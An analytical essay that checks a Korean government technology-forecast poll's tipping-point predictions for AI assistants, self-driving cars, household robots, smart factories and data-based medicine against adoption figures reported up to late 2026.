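Most innovations do not reach everyone, so KISTEP often multiplied the 16 percent by the share it expected a technology to reach eventually. A market forecast had self-driving cars making up 75 percent of new car sales in 2035, so KISTEP set the tipping point at 16 percent of that, or 12 percent of new car sales. It expected half of all homes to have an intelligent robot eventually, so the tipping point for robots was 8 percent of homes.

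The threshold is only as accurate as the guess about the final share. If robots turned out to suit only a fifth of homes, their tipping point under the same rule would be 3.2 percent.

Some technologies do not fit the rule at all, and the ministry's booklet sets out six types of definition.

| How the technology spreads | What counts as the tipping point | Example | World date | Korean date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
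| It replaces an older technology completely | 16% of the whole market | 16% of people with paralysis of all four limbs use a brain-computer interface | 2025 | 2032 |
| It replaces part of a market | 16% of the expected final share | Self-driving cars make up 12% of new car sales | 2023 | 2028 |
| It depends on a network | A minimum number of users or connections | A smart electricity grid serves a city of over a million people | 2022 | 2024 |
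| It spreads as soon as it works | The first finished product | A mobile product on sale has a rollable color screen | 2023 | 2023 |
| It needs new infrastructure | The first real use | A commercial tube train runs at 1,000 km/h or more | 2028 | 2033 |
| It has an unusual obstacle | A condition specific to the technology | Drones have at most two accidents per million flight hours | 2020 | 2024 |

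The forecasts for assistants, cars and household robots are more useful for judging spread because they are met only when the technology reaches a certain share of users, sales or homes. A forecast of a first product or railway line can be met without any spread. For example, a single tube train would be enough, even if nobody built another.

### The poll

The organizers began with 45 candidates from Korean and foreign lists of promising technologies and from the technology committee. Committee members answered a questionnaire on which candidates would most affect society and the economy. The overall committee then renamed, added and dropped some, which left 24. Committees also reviewed the definition of each technology.

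The experts who completed both rounds of the poll estimated dates for about two innovations each, on average. They also named the country they expected to reach each tipping point first. They chose the United States for assistants, cars and household robots, so the world dates for these three are forecasts for the United States.

All 24 world dates fall between 2020 and 2028, which is a suspiciously narrow range. Gene therapy, stem-cell treatment, carbon capture and household robots all have the same dates, 2024 for the world and 2028 for Korea, although they face very different obstacles. The dates may partly reflect a general feeling among the experts that a promising technology needs about eight more years.

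Far fewer people seem to have answered about assistants than about cars, so the forecast that matters most for AI may rest on one of the smaller samples. This is an inference from the percentages of respondents who chose each country as the leader. For assistants, 81.5 percent chose the United States, 7.7 percent each the EU and Japan, and 1.5 percent each Korea and China. Those figures fit 65 answers exactly (53, 5, 5, 1 and 1), though multiples of 65 would fit too. For cars, the smallest share is 0.2 percent, which requires at least 400 answers.

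### AI assistants arrived on time or early

KISTEP treated AI assistants as an application of cognitive computing, its name for computing that imitates human reasoning, learning and response. It set the tipping point at 16 percent of smartphone users having a personalized AI assistant that understood them and communicated in language. The experts expected the United States to reach this point in 2024 and Korea in 2027.

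Korea has already passed the 16 percent mark. It has about 52 million people, so 16 percent of its smartphone users is at most about 8.3 million. *ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea* (Nam, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had 18.76 million monthly users there in October 2026. ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026) puts the number at about 24.7 million for September, using data from the market tracker WiseApp. The counts differ by a large margin, about six million, but even the lower one is more than twice the threshold. Nam also reports that the number of users grew 43.8 percent in a year, which implies about 13 million in October 2025, already above the threshold. The Korean forecast was therefore at least two years too late.

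Surveys agree that use is widespread, though they measure different things:

- Microsoft's AI Economy Institute put the share of generative AI users in Korea at 40.6 percent in June 2026, as Cho (2026), in *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”*, reports. Korea ranked twelfth in the world.
- The Bank of Korea surveyed 16,342 employed people in August and September 2026 and found that 66.5 percent used generative AI at work. The figure was 51.8 percent in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited* (2026).
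- In an October 2026 poll of 802 Korean adults, 61 percent used ChatGPT, 59 percent used Google's Gemini and only 7 percent had never used generative AI, according to An and Choi (2026), in *챗GPT 61%·제미나이 59% '접전'*. The respondents answered through an app, so they are probably keener on technology than most people.

*한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서* (Song, 2026) gives a comparable workplace figure of 43 percent for the United States. The Pew Research Center found that 23 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT by February 2024 and 34 percent by mid-2025. Trying a chatbot once is a weaker test than using one as an assistant, but the forecast date of 2024 for the United States looks about right.

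The ministry defines the tipping point ambiguously, first as a share of smartphone users and a page later as a share of households. This makes little difference to the result, since a family of four with one user counts as a whole household.

It is harder to decide whether older voice assistants count. The ministry calls Apple's Siri an early cognitive computing service, and Pew found in 2017 that 42 percent of American adults used a voice assistant on their phones. If Siri counts, the United States had passed the tipping point within about a year of the poll of experts. But the experts presumably meant something more capable, since the definition requires an assistant that understands people.

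In An and Choi's poll, 60 percent used generative AI to look for information, which a strict reader might count as using a search engine rather than an assistant. But 37 percent used it for work such as writing and summarizing documents, which is closer to what a human assistant does, and that share is still well above 16 percent.

### The stages came in a different order

The ministry expected three more stages after assistants spread. AI would first help professionals such as doctors and lawyers by comparing its judgment with theirs and pointing out possible mistakes. It would then take a regular part in major political and economic decisions, using algorithms that could weigh conflicting values. In the last stage, "partial strong AI", it would have most human cognitive abilities and could discuss the wide range of topics that interest people.

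By late 2026 AI had reached part of the last stage without clearly completing the one before it. Chatbots could already discuss almost any topic when the public began using them, which was a large part of their appeal. Professionals got help at the same time, because a lawyer and a schoolchild can use the same chatbot. The ministry had imagined a separate step in which developers would build large databases of experts' past decisions for AI to learn from.

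The stage of major decisions is the hardest to judge because the ministry's description does not specify how large AI's part in a decision must be. An official who asks a chatbot to summarize the arguments beforehand has given AI some part, but the official still makes the decision.

The ministry expected assistants to change law and medicine by giving people far more information and helping them analyze it. It also warned that high prices could widen the gap between rich and poor. Free versions of the main chatbots have reduced that danger, although the best models usually cost money.

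Training people received 41.2 percent of the experts' answers on what the government's first priority should be, developing technology 30.9 percent and cooperation 13.3 percent. The ministry wanted AI in the school curriculum, shared computing facilities for researchers and public collections of Korean text. It favored looser medical and privacy rules so that developers could use more data. It also expected AI to have harmful effects on safety and recommended research in each field and a public debate on ethics.

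### Self-driving cars missed the world date

The experts expected self-driving cars to make up 12 percent of new car sales in the United States in 2023 and in Korea in 2028. Americans bought about 15.5 million new cars and light trucks in 2023, so 12 percent would have been nearly 1.9 million.

Carmakers fell far short of that. The ministry defines a self-driving car as one whose driver takes no part in accelerating, steering or braking. By 2023, Mercedes-Benz had come closest, with permission in California and Nevada for a system that could drive in slow traffic on some motorways.

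The experts' date of 2023 also conflicts with the market forecast behind the 12 percent threshold. In that forecast, sales in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region rise from 8,000 cars in 2020 to 95.4 million in 2035. If growth were steady, at 87 percent a year, sales would be about 52,000 in 2023 and would reach a 12 percent share only around 2032. The leading country could reach that share before the three regions as a whole, but a lead of nine years is hard to believe.

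A looser definition of "self-driving car" would reverse this conclusion. Many new cars can stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road, and such cars probably passed 12 percent of American sales before 2023. Somewhat confusingly, the ministry describes a 2013 Mercedes with early features of this kind as a self-driving car at an initial stage, but its formal definition excludes any car that needs a driver's help.

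The order of events also differed from the forecast. The ministry expected driverless taxis to appear in a few well-equipped areas at about the tipping point. Cars would then drive themselves on motorways, and only later on ordinary city streets, once vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians could all exchange data. Finally, they would drive from door to door, and many would have no steering wheel.

Driverless taxis did arrive long before sales reached 12 percent. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It began on city streets and did not offer motorway rides to the public until November 2025. Its cars rely mainly on their own sensors and detailed maps, so the service did not depend on pedestrians carrying transmitters.

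Taxis also make new car sales a less reliable measure. A taxi can carry dozens of passengers a day, so driverless travel could become common in a city where few residents buy a self-driving car, and the 12 percent rule would miss much of that change.

The Korean forecast is for 2028, two years from now, so it can't be judged yet. For it to come true, about 200,000 of the roughly 1.6 or 1.7 million new cars Koreans buy that year would have to be self-driving, which would be a very fast rise.

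The ministry thought self-driving cars would become places to work and live in, prevent accidents and help older drivers. It expected makers of sensors, electronics and software to become more important in the car industry. Better rules made up 24.8 percent of the experts' answers on policy, training 22.5 percent and infrastructure 22.4 percent. The ministry asked for safety standards, insurance and recall rules, and a public agreement on whom a car should protect when a crash is unavoidable.

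### Household robots and the vacuum cleaner problem

The experts expected intelligent robots in 8 percent of American homes by 2024 and 8 percent of Korean homes by 2028. The ministry based its hopes on an aging population, the growing number of people who live alone, and fast 5G mobile networks.

The ministry expected the first popular robots to hold conversations or let relatives who live far apart communicate through them. More sociable robots would follow, then factory robots that work beside people. Robots for nursing and housework would come last, after the tipping point.

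Conversational robots failed to catch on. Eight percent of the more than 130 million households in the United States is over 10 million homes. The ministry's leading example was Pepper, a talking robot from the Japanese company SoftBank, which made only about 27,000 before pausing production in 2020. Another example was Jibo, a small American home robot whose maker went out of business in 2018. If a household robot must talk with its owner and act on its own, the world forecast was wrong by a wide margin.

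Robot vacuum cleaners make the result less clear. The ministry's definition covers robots that use a network to communicate with people and provide services such as "emotional conversation", information and help with housework. An internet-connected vacuum cleaner helps with housework, and many models obey spoken commands, but few owners would call that emotional conversation. The chapter on robots doesn't make clear whether vacuum cleaners count, though a diagram in the booklet's battery chapter uses a robot vacuum as its example of a robot. If vacuum cleaners count, the United States had probably reached 8 percent by 2024.

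The stricter reading seems closer to what the experts meant. The ministry wrote that no Korean company had yet brought an intelligent robot of this kind to market. Samsung and LG already sold robot vacuums, so the ministry probably wasn't counting them.

The success of AI assistants may help explain the failure of talking robots. Phones and smart speakers provided conversation and information at a much lower price, so a robot had to offer something that needed a body, such as housework, which is much harder for a machine. The experts forecast assistants and robots separately and gave both a world date of 2024, although the success of one could reduce demand for the other.

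The forecast date for Korea, 2028, is still ahead. Korea may already have met the forecast on the looser reading, but meeting it on the stricter one would require very rapid change in the next two years.

The ministry predicted that more people would turn to robots for company and come to see them as partners in life. It also warned that smarter factory robots would replace workers and that Korea had to prepare for a shortage of jobs. Technology development received 31.3 percent of the answers on government priorities, training 28.0 percent and cooperation 17.6 percent. The ministry considered the most urgent need to be a "killer app", a use attractive enough to make people buy a robot.

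### Factories and medicine

Two other forecasts depend heavily on AI and data. Both Korean dates fell in 2025.

| | Smart factories | Data-based personalized medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping point | 16% of all factories are advanced smart factories | Doctors use nationally integrated medical data on at least 100,000 people |
| World date | 2020 (Germany) | 2021 (United States) |
| Korean date | 2025 | 2025 |
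| Expected later stages | Flexible production, goods made for individual customers, factories that learn and improve by themselves | Use for all diseases, treatment of conditions that doctors cannot yet explain, changes to hospital staffing and the health system |
| Top priority for government | Infrastructure (33.8%) | Better rules and institutions (31.9%) |

The factory forecast is about advanced smart factories, which link design, production, purchasing and distribution in real time and are at the top of the ministry's four-step scale. In 2014 the Korean government planned to convert 10,000 small and medium-sized factories into smart factories by 2020. It later raised the target to 30,000 and reached it in 2022, but most of those factories were only on the lowest step. In both Korea and Germany, many factories use some digital technology but few have connected everything, so Korea almost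 certainly missed the 2025 date and Germany very probably missed 2020.

Whether the medical forecast came true depends on which data count. Korea's national health insurance has records on enough people, nearly the whole population. But the ministry wanted one system that combined treatment records, genetic information and data from daily life for doctors to use with patients, and Korea was still assembling a national collection of that kind in 2025.

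England nearly reached the threshold before any of the forecast dates. By December 2018 its health service had sequenced 100,000 genomes from about 85,000 patients and relatives, and doctors used some of the results in diagnosis. Only 5.5 percent of the Korean experts had expected the EU, which then included Britain, to be first.
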